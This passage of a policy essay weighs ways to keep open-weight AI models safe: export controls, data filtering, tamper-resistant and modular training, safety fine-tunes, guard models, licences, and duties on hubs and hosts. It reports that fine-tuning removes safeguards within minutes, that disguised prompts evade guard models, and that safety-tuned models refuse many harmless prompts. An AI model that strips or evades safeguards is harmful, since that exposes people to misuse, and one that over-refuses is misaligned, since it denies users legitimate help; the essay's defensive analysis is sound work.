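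Attesting a whole training run is much harder and remains a research problem. In one method, the chips periodically record a short digital fingerprint of the weights, and the developer keeps the full weights from those moments, along with the data and code. An inspector then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and checks that the results match the fingerprints closely enough. If they do, the inspector has good evidence that the declared data produced the declared model.

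Of the three techniques, only attestation could show that a developer had included safety training and that the published file was the result. It wouldn't show whether the training worked. For an open-weight model, it is easier to find that out by downloading and testing the model. Attestation would be most useful for claims that are hard to check from the finished weights, such as a claim that the developer kept dangerous virology papers out of the pre-training data.

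Gomes wants to combine attestation with a cap on how much computing a chip will do for jobs that don't have it. He lists this among the defences against people who fine-tune away a model's safeguards. But that fine-tuning takes only minutes on a large cluster, so a cap low enough to stop it would also stop students and small companies from doing harmless work, unless they all submitted to attestation. The proposal makes more sense as a defence against secret large-scale training. Gomes acknowledges that it would be difficult to deal with older chips, run attestation at scale and protect civil liberties.

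### The Fable directive and the limits of controlling weights

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it, and officials cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards.

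The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to add new guardrails and classifiers (automatic filters) against such workarounds.

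*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) takes the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. This view has some merit, since the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the directive and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. But the government did get stronger safeguards within three weeks, faster than any of the bills in Congress could have, and it could do so only because Anthropic had kept the weights private.

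*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once weights are public, but that export controls can still work if applied only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something users or developers can't easily bypass.

Public weights are a poor point at which to apply controls. American export rules generally don't cover published software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added a control on the weights of some advanced models, but only closed ones. The government never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification for weights. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and ineffective, and that decisions about how to release each model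 should depend on its particular risks.

Governments can therefore act only before publication, when an order can still keep the weights private, or afterwards through the hardware people need to run the model. A company that wants to offer Kimi K3 to thousands of customers needs a data centre. The November rule is meant to limit computing for running advanced models as well as for training them, but it applies only to firms from the listed countries. An American or European company can host the same Chinese model without needing a licence under this rule, and a model small enough to fit on a laptop can run without a data centre.

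### Whether access to computing depends on safety

Chip controls limit who can train a model. They affect how the model behaves only if developers must take safety measures to get the chips. Otherwise they restrict Chinese developers but not American ones, regardless of how careful each developer is.

The November rule has no such exchange. Its restrictions depend on where a customer is based, how much computing it gets and whether it is running a recommender system. The bureau worries about misuse, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but it responds by restricting computing. A licence holder could publish a model with no safety training unless officials chose to add their own condition.

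A May 2025 policy statement comes closer to considering the model itself. Under the statement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, exporters may need a licence for chips used to train a model if they know the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an arms-embargoed country. But the statement doesn't offer developers permission in return for removing a dangerous ability or adding a safeguard.

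The US government is willing to attach conditions to chip sales. The January 2026 terms for selling some advanced chips to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to US customers. The recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment. These conditions cover the chips and who uses them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that verifying end use will be very hard inside China, where companies can redirect chips after import and hide behind shell companies.

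A safety condition would be easier to verify in one respect. Suppose a Chinese developer could rent more than the threshold amount of computing if it agreed to have its model tested after tampering, and to withhold the weights if the model failed. American officials could check compliance by downloading whatever the developer published and running the tests themselves, without visiting the data centre. If the developer had broken the agreement, they couldn't recall the model, but they could refuse the next licence. The case-by-case review in the November rule seems to leave room for such an arrangement, though nobody has announced one.

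Gomes argues that restrictions alone push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, and that governments should offer subsidised, monitored cloud computing as an alternative. This would give developers in countries with few chips of their own a reason to accept supervision. It would also give a regulator a point at which to impose safety duties, but monitoring doesn't make a model safer unless someone also specifies what the developer must do.

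This kind of bargain works only if developers need the computing on offer. A developer with enough domestic or smuggled chips can decline it, and an American developer that buys its chips at home doesn't need an export licence. People who modify a finished model need so little computing that they wouldn't have to apply for one either. For example, the 100-million-token fine-tune would take a little over three minutes on a cluster just below the November threshold.

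## The case for building safety into the weights and sharing it among developers

Export controls miss the people who modify finished models, but these people nearly always start from weights that a larger developer trained. Supporters of built-in safety argue that if those weights contain a safeguard, every copy, compressed version and fine-tune starts out with it, and nobody has to find or police them. For the IBM model with 146 derivatives, one developer would add the safeguard once, to the original model.

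To give wide coverage, a safeguard built into the weights has to survive what people do to them, including deliberate attempts to remove it. Existing methods vary widely in how well they resist such attempts. The safeguard also has to be inexpensive and take little away from the model's abilities, because nobody can easily force a developer in another country to adopt it. But even a safeguard that a determined attacker could remove would help with developers who skip safety training because they lack the staff for it, or who accidentally undo its effects while improving something else.

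### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge is to leave that knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology.

Their filter had two stages, a list of key terms and a small classifier. A language model drew up the list from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data. The classifier then estimated whether each remaining document was dangerous or ordinary biology. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the pre-training documents.

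Running the classifier took about 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. This share should shrink for larger models, because the computing needed to check a document doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the same filter would add about 0.06 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original set, so the team dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version where the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

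The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after further training on harmless text. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles how a finished model processes dangerous text. Filtering therefore has a big advantage for open weights, since most people who fine-tune a model only want to improve it at something like coding and won't check whether they have broken a safeguard.

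However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, such as a pasted scientific paper or access to a search engine. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. To help with a pathogen, a model needs particular facts that come from a small number of documents, but it needs no rare facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Filtering therefore suits biological weapons best of the three common baseline constraints. It suits cyberattacks much less well, because the same knowledge helps defenders.

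Results also depend on how well the developer filters the data. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They add that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to work out why one filter succeeds and another fails.

### Training against simulated tampering

Filtering the training data is expensive once a developer has trained its model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) describes TAR, a method that starts from a trained model. TAR first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as training the model to forget a dangerous subject. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model to get the dangerous ability back. It measures how well each attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks would work less well,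 while trying to keep the model's other abilities intact.

The two goals appear as two terms in the quantity that training minimises:

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is a penalty that is low when the attack has failed, and E is the average over many different attacks. L_retain is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities. It adds the model's error in predicting harmless text to a measure of how far the model's internal activity on that text has changed since the loop began. The developer sets the two λ values to decide how much each goal matters.

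The choice of L_TR was crucial. Tamirisa and colleagues got much better results by rewarding uncertainty than by maximizing the attacker's prediction error, which is the more obvious option. Rewarding uncertainty trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over the possible next words after an attack on its weights. When they maximized the error instead, it shot up at the start of each simulated attack, but the attacker soon recovered.

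TAR's drawback is that it makes the model less capable. The team applied it to a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and tested the model on general questions with four options, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Protecting against biological misuse cut the score from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent, which is about 30 per cent of the model's lead over guessing. Protecting against cybersecurity misuse cut it less, from 68.2 to 60.7 per cent. Older unlearning methods lowered the score by only about two points, but they resisted tampering far less well. A developer that competes on benchmark scores is unlikely to accept TAR's losses voluntarily.

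### Putting risky knowledge in removable parts

Filtering has a cost of its own, since a vaccine researcher may need the virology that the developer threw away. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to keep such knowledge and still leave it out of a public release. The team, from AE Studio and Anthropic, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each risky subject. The output of a layer is:

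h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the large core, which is always on, so m₁ is always 1. The other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. The core and the virology module both process a batch about virology. The module always learns from it, but the core learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). For general text, the core always learns, and the program occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. By the end, most of the knowledge specific to virology is in the virology module, which the developer can delete.

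Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. They scored each model by the fraction of its training that a normal model would need to predict text on a subject equally well, so a lower score on a removed subject is better. The modular models closely matched filtered ones. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, the modular models did much better, scoring 0.60 on removed subjects against 0.85 for filtered models. Filtering lets unlabelled virology text into the whole model, whereas the virology module seems to absorb much of it. Real labels will have gaps, so this could matter a lot in practice.

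Modules save little for a developer that wants to publish a single safe model, because filtering also takes one training run. But five versions would take five runs with filtering and only one with modules. A company could sell the complete model to approved laboratories and publish the weights without the virology module, which would let it keep its best customers without giving up safety. In its July statement, Anthropic named modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

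It is still an early result. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used a related method on models of up to 32 billion parameters, attaching removable parts to a finished model. That would suit developers who can't afford pre-training, but it can confine only what the model learns after the parts are attached, so any virology already in the model stays there.

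### Reference safety fine-tunes

Most small developers can't redo pre-training, but they can fine-tune. A reference safety fine-tune is a published safety-trained version of a model, or the data and recipe for one, that others can adopt. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good test case because several teams retrained it. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the model's safety was moderate on its own and superior when combined with the company's external risk controls, which people who download the weights don't get.

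Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, fine-tuned smaller models that DeepSeek had made from R1 on 15,000 of R1's own refusals. They had noticed that R1's reasoning often identified a risk but R1 helped anyway, so they gave it harmful requests, told it to refuse whenever it found a clear risk, and kept the answers in which it refused. The table shows full refusals before and after fine-tuning, on 200 unsafe prompts and on 250 safe ones that superficially resemble them. The last column is the average score on five tests, four of mathematics, science and coding and one of truthfulness.

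| Parameters | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 37.6 → 37.4 |
| 7 billion | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 55.7 → 56.0 |
| 8 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 54.1 → 55.1 |
| 14 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 66.4 → 68.7 |
| 32 billion | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 69.7 → 70.3 |

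The models kept almost all of their reasoning ability. Excluding the truthfulness test, on which retraining improved scores, the 32-billion-parameter model lost about one point. The main drawback, shown in the third column, is that the models refused more safe prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model went from refusing one in twelve to refusing nearly nine in ten, although Zhang and colleagues describe the rise in refusals as slight. Users will look for a way around a model that refuses this often, and some will switch to one with its safeguards removed. The larger models did much better, though the best of them still refused almost a fifth of the safe prompts.

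High refusal rates can also give a false impression of safety. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two other safety-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. Both behaved safely on every direct harmful request, while the original did so on 72 per cent. They were less reliable when they had to piece together a harmful aim scattered through a long text.

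Retraining can also repair accidental damage to a model's safety. DeepSeek made its smaller models by training Alibaba's and Meta's models on R1's outputs. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested six of them at the state-owned operator China Unicom and found that four had become worse at recognising risky content, with one of Alibaba's models falling from 91.6 to 81.9 per cent. The team then fine-tuned the whole R1 family on about 50,000 examples, mixing safety data with worked reasoning to preserve the models' reasoning ability. The refusal rate on risky questions rose by 18.4 percentage points with no significant loss of reasoning, and China Unicom published the repaired models.

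The Chinese benchmark covers discrimination, commercial violations and "violation of values", most of which belongs in a content policy rather than a baseline constraint. The same problem is much more obvious in two other versions of R1. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* model card, Microsoft's version produces less harmful content than the original and answers most of the questions that R1 had blocked, including some on Chinese politics. Huawei and Zhejiang University instead built theirs to avoid politically sensitive topics. Huawei said in a public post that the model was "nearly 100% successful" at this and lost less than 1 per cent in performance, but that the success rate dropped to 40 per cent when users disguised their requests, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*.

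Neither company would want the other's version, but they could probably share examples of refusing to help with a biological weapon. That is a good reason to publish baseline safety data separately from everything else. Some of this sharing already happens. Microsoft took 110,000 of its training examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit.

### Guard models

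A guard model is a separate model that checks inputs and outputs and blocks those that break a policy. Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are all free to download. Someone running a model at home can leave the guard out, but a host can use the same guard with every model it offers, including models with little safety training.

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own guard with many others on nine sets of test questions. It reports F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

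| Guard model | Requests | Responses | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 65.5 | 64.4 | 62 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 80.7 | 78.0 | 33 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 ms |
| REALGUARD (8 billion) | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 ms |

The smallest Qwen3Guard does nearly as well as the largest, so a host can run a guard with very little extra compute. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter guard adds about a quarter to the compute needed to process text with Kimi K2.5, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version adds about 2 per cent.

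A guard model's accuracy can change when people try to fool it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models on 1,445 prompts, many of which disguised a harmful request. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 82.0 per cent of the harmful prompts and let through 91.2 per cent of the harmless ones. The Llama Guard models let through at least 97 per cent of harmless prompts but caught at most 21.8 per cent of harmful ones.

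Even the better result would cause many false alarms. Suppose a host handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At Qwen3Guard's rates, it would stop 82 of those and also block about 88,000 innocent ones. Ordinary requests are probably easier to judge than the test prompts, so the real number of false alarms should be lower. Still, a host has a strong reason to make its guard more lenient.

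A host that downloads a guard still has to decide what counts as a violation. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, so the host must write one. The model's accuracy depends partly on that policy, so it has no single accuracy figure. Qwen3Guard labels borderline cases "controversial", and the host chooses whether to block them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, blocking them lowered the largest version's score on requests from 83.7 to 76.5 but raised its score on responses by about two points.

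Some newer guards, such as *PGuard* (2026), detect warning signs inside the main model instead of running a second one. PGuard's developers had to set its alarm threshold using a separate batch of labelled examples, and did the same for two rival guards that had no official settings. A small host may not have anyone who can do this well. A common baseline policy with tested settings for each popular guard would spare hosts much of this work.

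### Whether a shared safeguard spreads a shared flaw

If thousands of models use the same safety data or the same guard, an attack that works on one may work on all of them. Sharing is already common. *TRACE* (2026) lists guard models, of which at least six build on Meta's Llama models and at least six were trained partly on the same public dataset of human preferences.

Shared blind spots weaken the usual advice to combine several safeguards. Suppose two safeguards each miss 18 per cent of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about 3 per cent will get past both. If they learned the same blind spot from the same data, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

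Sharing also lets more people test the same safeguard, and one repair can help everybody. A host can quickly replace a faulty guard, but a flaw in published weights stays in every existing copy. So it makes most sense to share the baseline policy and the tests widely, while encouraging hosts to use guards from different families. For a small developer that would otherwise do no safety training, even a flawed shared dataset is a clear improvement.

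### Who pays and who adopts

The developer bears the cost of a safeguard, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise be victims. Customers rarely ask for safeguards. Cursor's published criteria for choosing a base model concerned coding and keeping track of state, so a model that refused more often would have had no advantage.

Adoption of separate "safe" versions has been poor. The model card for Microsoft's version of R1 shows 284 downloads in a month and no company offering to run it through Hugging Face. The *MAI DS R1* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, lists no provider since 12 December 2025. Safety may not be the main reason, since few people can run a model with 671 billion parameters and DeepSeek had released a newer R1 in May 2025. But every reference fine-tune will face this last problem, because somebody has to redo the work each time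 a better base model appears.

Safeguards are therefore most likely to spread when people get them without having to choose them. If DeepSeek had trained R1 on the public safety data before releasing it, everyone who downloaded the model would have received the safety-trained version. The same applies to companies that host models. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528* page warns cloud customers that the model is less aligned than others and recommends using it with Microsoft's content filter. Turning the filter on by default would reach more customers than recommending it.

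Companies sometimes have a commercial reason to build safety into a model's weights. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* describes a security model that the company trained to forget material on weapons, violence and harm to children. Security specialists need a model that doesn't constantly refuse to discuss hacking, and Microsoft can offer them one more safely if the model contains little information about other dangerous subjects. Microsoft also monitors how customers use the model, which it couldn't do if it published the weights.

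In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars in total to American developers of open-weight models, paid only when they deliver models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Government agencies that benefit most from running their own models would also give preference to secure American ones. Leading closed developers could sell smaller American companies the right to train on their models' outputs. Hedlin expects better safeguards to spread through the new models, and wants the United States to share its methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

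Paying for results is sensible, because it rewards developers for a benefit that their customers won't pay for. But a subsidised model spreads its safeguards only if people choose it, and Hedlin acknowledges that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Sharing methods could therefore achieve more than subsidising competitors to those models. Chinese developers would have little reason to refuse a data filter that adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of training and doesn't lower their models' scores, though they would have good reason to refuse something like TAR.

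## The case for binding users by licence and policing model hubs and hosts

A developer that builds no safeguards into its weights still needs hubs, hosts and payment firms to get its model to the public. Supporters of this approach want to put duties on those companies. Most people get models through a fairly small number of businesses that a regulator can identify and fine, even though anyone can copy a model.

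Downloads are also concentrated within each hub. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models at the end of July 2026, and 1.5 per cent of them accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of its summer report in the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻. That is about 44,000 models, few enough for a hub to screen. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports even greater concentration, with about 200 models making up nearly half of all downloads.

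Downloads are a poor guide to use, though, because a host can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of Hugging Face's historical downloads, and those with over 100 billion for only 1 per cent. Duties on hubs therefore matter most for small models, and duties on hosts for large ones.

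### What a use licence can require

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache let people use, change and sell a model for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice and meet a few other formalities. A behavioural-use licence adds a list of prohibited uses. The best-known family is RAIL (Responsible AI Licences), and Meta's Llama licence works in much the same way.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven of these licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) studied an online licence generator that offers 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. People used it to make over 300 licences in 14 months. They often picked clauses about disinformation and seldom picked ones about death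 or injury, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing a death. Many of these clauses belong in a content policy, and a baseline constraint would need only a few.

A behavioural-use licence covers derivative models by requiring people to pass on its terms. Google's older *Gemma Terms of Use* required anyone who shared a Gemma model or a derivative to give each recipient a copy of the agreement. Modifiers could add their own terms only if these didn't conflict with Google's, which included a separate policy on prohibited uses. If one company fine-tuned Gemma and another compressed the result, the last user was supposed to receive the same restrictions as the first.

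Licence terms restrain only those who care about breaking a contract. They won't stop someone planning a biological attack, but a cloud company with a legal department will probably comply.

### What the leading licences say in 2026

Behavioural-use terms have always been a minority choice. McDuff and colleagues found them on 12.1 per cent of the roughly 650,000 Hugging Face models that had a licence, while 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source licences. Several of the largest developers have since dropped them. People had already made more than 100,000 variants of earlier Gemma models when Google released Gemma 4, the first Gemma under Apache 2.0, on 2 April 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents having no "prescriptive terms of service" as an advantage. Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026) reports that Meta has also switched to Apache 2.0.

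Competition explains much of this. In April 2025, Willison wrote that Llama's licence was just restrictive enough to make people choose something else, now that good alternatives existed. DeepSeek used a custom licence for V3 but moved to MIT with R1, and many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache licences that year.

The leading Chinese developers have made their licences more restrictive again in 2026, mostly to protect their income. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reports that Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 is under the Apache licence, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter version has commercial restrictions. DeepSeek's V4-Flash still uses the MIT licence, according to Forkast.

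| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices |
| Qwen 3.8 (2.4 trillion) | Custom | Commercial restrictions |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | MIT | Keep notices |
| Kimi K3 | Custom | Obey the law; large hosts need a separate agreement |
| GLM-5.3 | Custom | Hosts with revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review |
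| MiniMax M3 | Custom | Prohibited uses; agreement needed above a revenue threshold |

The commercial clauses may be more useful for safety than the old lists of banned uses. The newsletter Interconnected points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds Kimi K3's threshold of $20 million a year. Moonshot therefore has to negotiate with nearly every large host, and it could require them to run a guard model. The clause also covers derivatives, so a host couldn't avoid it by running a fine-tuned copy. Moonshot exempts services that only relay requests to another company's machines, but the company running the model would still need an agreement.

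GLM-5.3's licence comes closest to such a duty. Its developer, Z.ai, decides what the security review covers and how to conduct it. But very few hosts have revenue above $10 billion, and American cloud companies may not welcome a security inspection by a Chinese competitor.

### How often the restrictions disappear

Restrictions often get lost as models pass from one developer to another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that the licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 links between a model and its derivative on Hugging Face. Most changes were from restrictive terms, such as those of Gemma and Llama, to looser ones. Developers who changed Gemma's terms most often chose Apache or MIT, which contain none of Gemma's restrictions. Since many of the original models already had permissive licences, the rate for restrictive ones could be much higher than 15 per cent.

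Far more restrictions disappear when somebody builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, using licence labels on Hugging Face and GitHub. AI-specific licences such as RAIL and Llama survived only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has one of these licences, but of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 declared one that was not AI-specific. Permissive licences, by contrast, survived the whole chain 95.1 per cent of the time.

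An earlier study by the same team, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that applications kept AI-specific licence terms even less often, in 0.4 per cent of cases. It also found that 35.5 per cent of all links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. That second figure depends heavily on which licences one treats as compatible. It was 3.2 per cent when the team used a table from a European Commission tool, and 1.1 per cent with a table from another study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those tables miss the special terms in AI licences, which seems right.

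But both studies looked at labels, and a missing label doesn't prove a breach. A programmer can put an MIT licence on their own code and separately tell users to accept Meta's terms for the model. A missing label also doesn't prove that anyone used the model for something forbidden, but a user who relies on the label won't learn what the developer prohibited.

A hub could fix part of this with little effort. Hugging Face already records the parent model of many derivatives, so it could copy the parent's terms onto the new page and ask the uploader to explain any change. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that choosing a compatible licence would resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts they found between models and applications. Missing licences are a larger problem, since RedMonk (2026) found in May that almost 70 per cent of models on Hugging Face had no licence.

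### Whether a developer can enforce its terms

No court seems to have enforced a behavioural-use clause against someone who misused an AI model. The nearest precedents come from ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Court of Milan ruling that a company retroactively lost its open-source licence because it broke the terms, so its commercial distribution infringed copyright.

It is uncertain whether a court would treat weights the same way. American copyright requires a human author, and an algorithm sets the numbers in a weights file. If copyright doesn't protect weights, the developer has to rely on contract law. A contract normally binds only people who accepted it, and someone who got a copy from a stranger might not have.

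Developers have still used copyright claims to get files taken down. In March 2023, after the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked, Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice for a program that downloaded them. Copies of the weights continued to circulate.

A developer also has to find out about the misuse. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". Software that scans code can detect that a program uses a particular model, but it can't easily detect whether the program is being used to harass somebody. Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, yet users had to discover for themselves that Cursor's Composer 2 used it. Moonshot said it had authorised this use. If outsiders can overlook the origin of such a prominent product, a developer has little hope of policing thousands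 of obscure ones by itself.

### What hubs do now

Hubs can act without waiting for a developer to sue, because uploaders and downloaders must both accept the hub's rules. Hugging Face, for example, bans sexual content involving minors. In 2022 it cut off access to a language model trained on posts from 4chan, a message board notorious for racist abuse.

A model hub can also let publishers require users to log in, share contact details and accept the publisher's conditions before downloading a model. The publisher can choose to approve each request by hand. This gives the publisher a record of who agreed to the licence and stops people from downloading a dangerous model on a whim, though anyone granted access can upload an unrestricted copy elsewhere.

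Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024) why hubs find moderation difficult. A model can contain forbidden material, in the sense that it reproduces what it learned, but it is also a general tool with uses its maker didn't plan. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but may have to run a model many times to judge it. Testing whether a model produces child abuse images could itself be a crime.

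Language models stripped of their refusals are available on mainstream hubs alongside the originals, and uploaders often advertise the change. A hub could start with the advertised models, which it can find without special detection tools. It might ban stripped versions of the most capable models and restrict access to weaker ones, since some people want them for fiction or security research. Uploaders would soon learn to describe their models less honestly, and the hub would then have to recognise altered copies from their weights.

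The law currently gives hubs little reason to remove language models that have been stripped of their safeguards. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' material can become liable if it learns that something is illegal and leaves it up. But in most countries a stripped model isn't illegal in itself, so a complaint about one doesn't trigger that liability.

### Duties for companies that run models

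Counter-terrorism specialists proposed in July 2026 that safety obligations should follow a model through its supply chain, from the developer to the hubs and hosts. Hosts would carry out proportionate checks on customers who run large-scale deployments of models stripped of safeguards. Proportionality matters because a student trying out a small model poses much less danger than an anonymous customer running a large one around the clock.

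The safety measures a host can reasonably take depend on what it sells. Hosts that choose the model, run it and charge for each request know which model they offer and can pass every request through a guard model. Other companies rent out bare machines, and customers load whatever weights they like. These companies could verify who their large customers are and act on complaints, but they couldn't filter requests without inspecting private work, which confidential computing is designed to prevent.

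A voluntary scheme would put careful hosts at a disadvantage. Most of the hosts that offered Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a strict filter would have given customers a reason to switch. Legally requiring every host to filter would remove that reason, and marketplaces that send requests to many hosts could enforce the requirement by dropping any that didn't comply.

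Liability would be a blunter way to get the same result. American officials reportedly considered making hosts liable for the Chinese models they run. A host that might have to pay damages would test a model before offering it, or at least buy insurance from someone who would. But it could also simply drop every Chinese model, including safe ones, and liability based on nationality would not cover an American model with its safeguards removed. By September, Washington had debated an outright ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A better rule would make a host liable if it skipped specified checks, wherever the model came from.

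### Image models altered to show child abuse

AI-generated sexual images of children are the best test of this approach, because developers, hubs, hosts, payment firms and police have all tried to stop the models that make them. People made many of these models by altering Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in 2022, even though its RAIL licence forbade using it to exploit or harm minors.

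The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, examined one dark-web forum in 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under British law. As the technology improved, the number of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse that the foundation identified rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

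Companies began to act in late 2023. That December, OctoML stopped supplying computing to Civitai, a large hub for image models, after the news site 404 Media reported on what Civitai's users were generating. In the same month, researchers at Stanford found child abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and the publisher withdrew the dataset. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version of the model, was popular with people who made abusive images. Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users had already stored copies.

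Payment firms had a more visible effect. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped serving it over AI-generated explicit content in general. Civitai tightened its rules under this pressure, and that month it banned models made to depict real people, also citing new laws on intimate images. The ban mostly affected models of adults, especially famous women, but it removed a tool that people could also use against children they knew.

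Criminal law can reach people who aren't bound by a hub's rules. In February 2025 the British government introduced a Crime and Policing Bill that would make it an offence to make, possess or distribute an AI model designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers only models made or adapted for that purpose, so it doesn't apply to general-purpose image generators. That November the government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models could produce such images, so that developers could look for the problem without committing a crime.

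A similar offence for language models would be harder to draft, because a model that never refuses can also help a novelist or a security tester, whereas a model adapted to make child abuse images has no legitimate use. Legislators would probably have to limit the offence to models altered specifically to help with, say, biological weapons.

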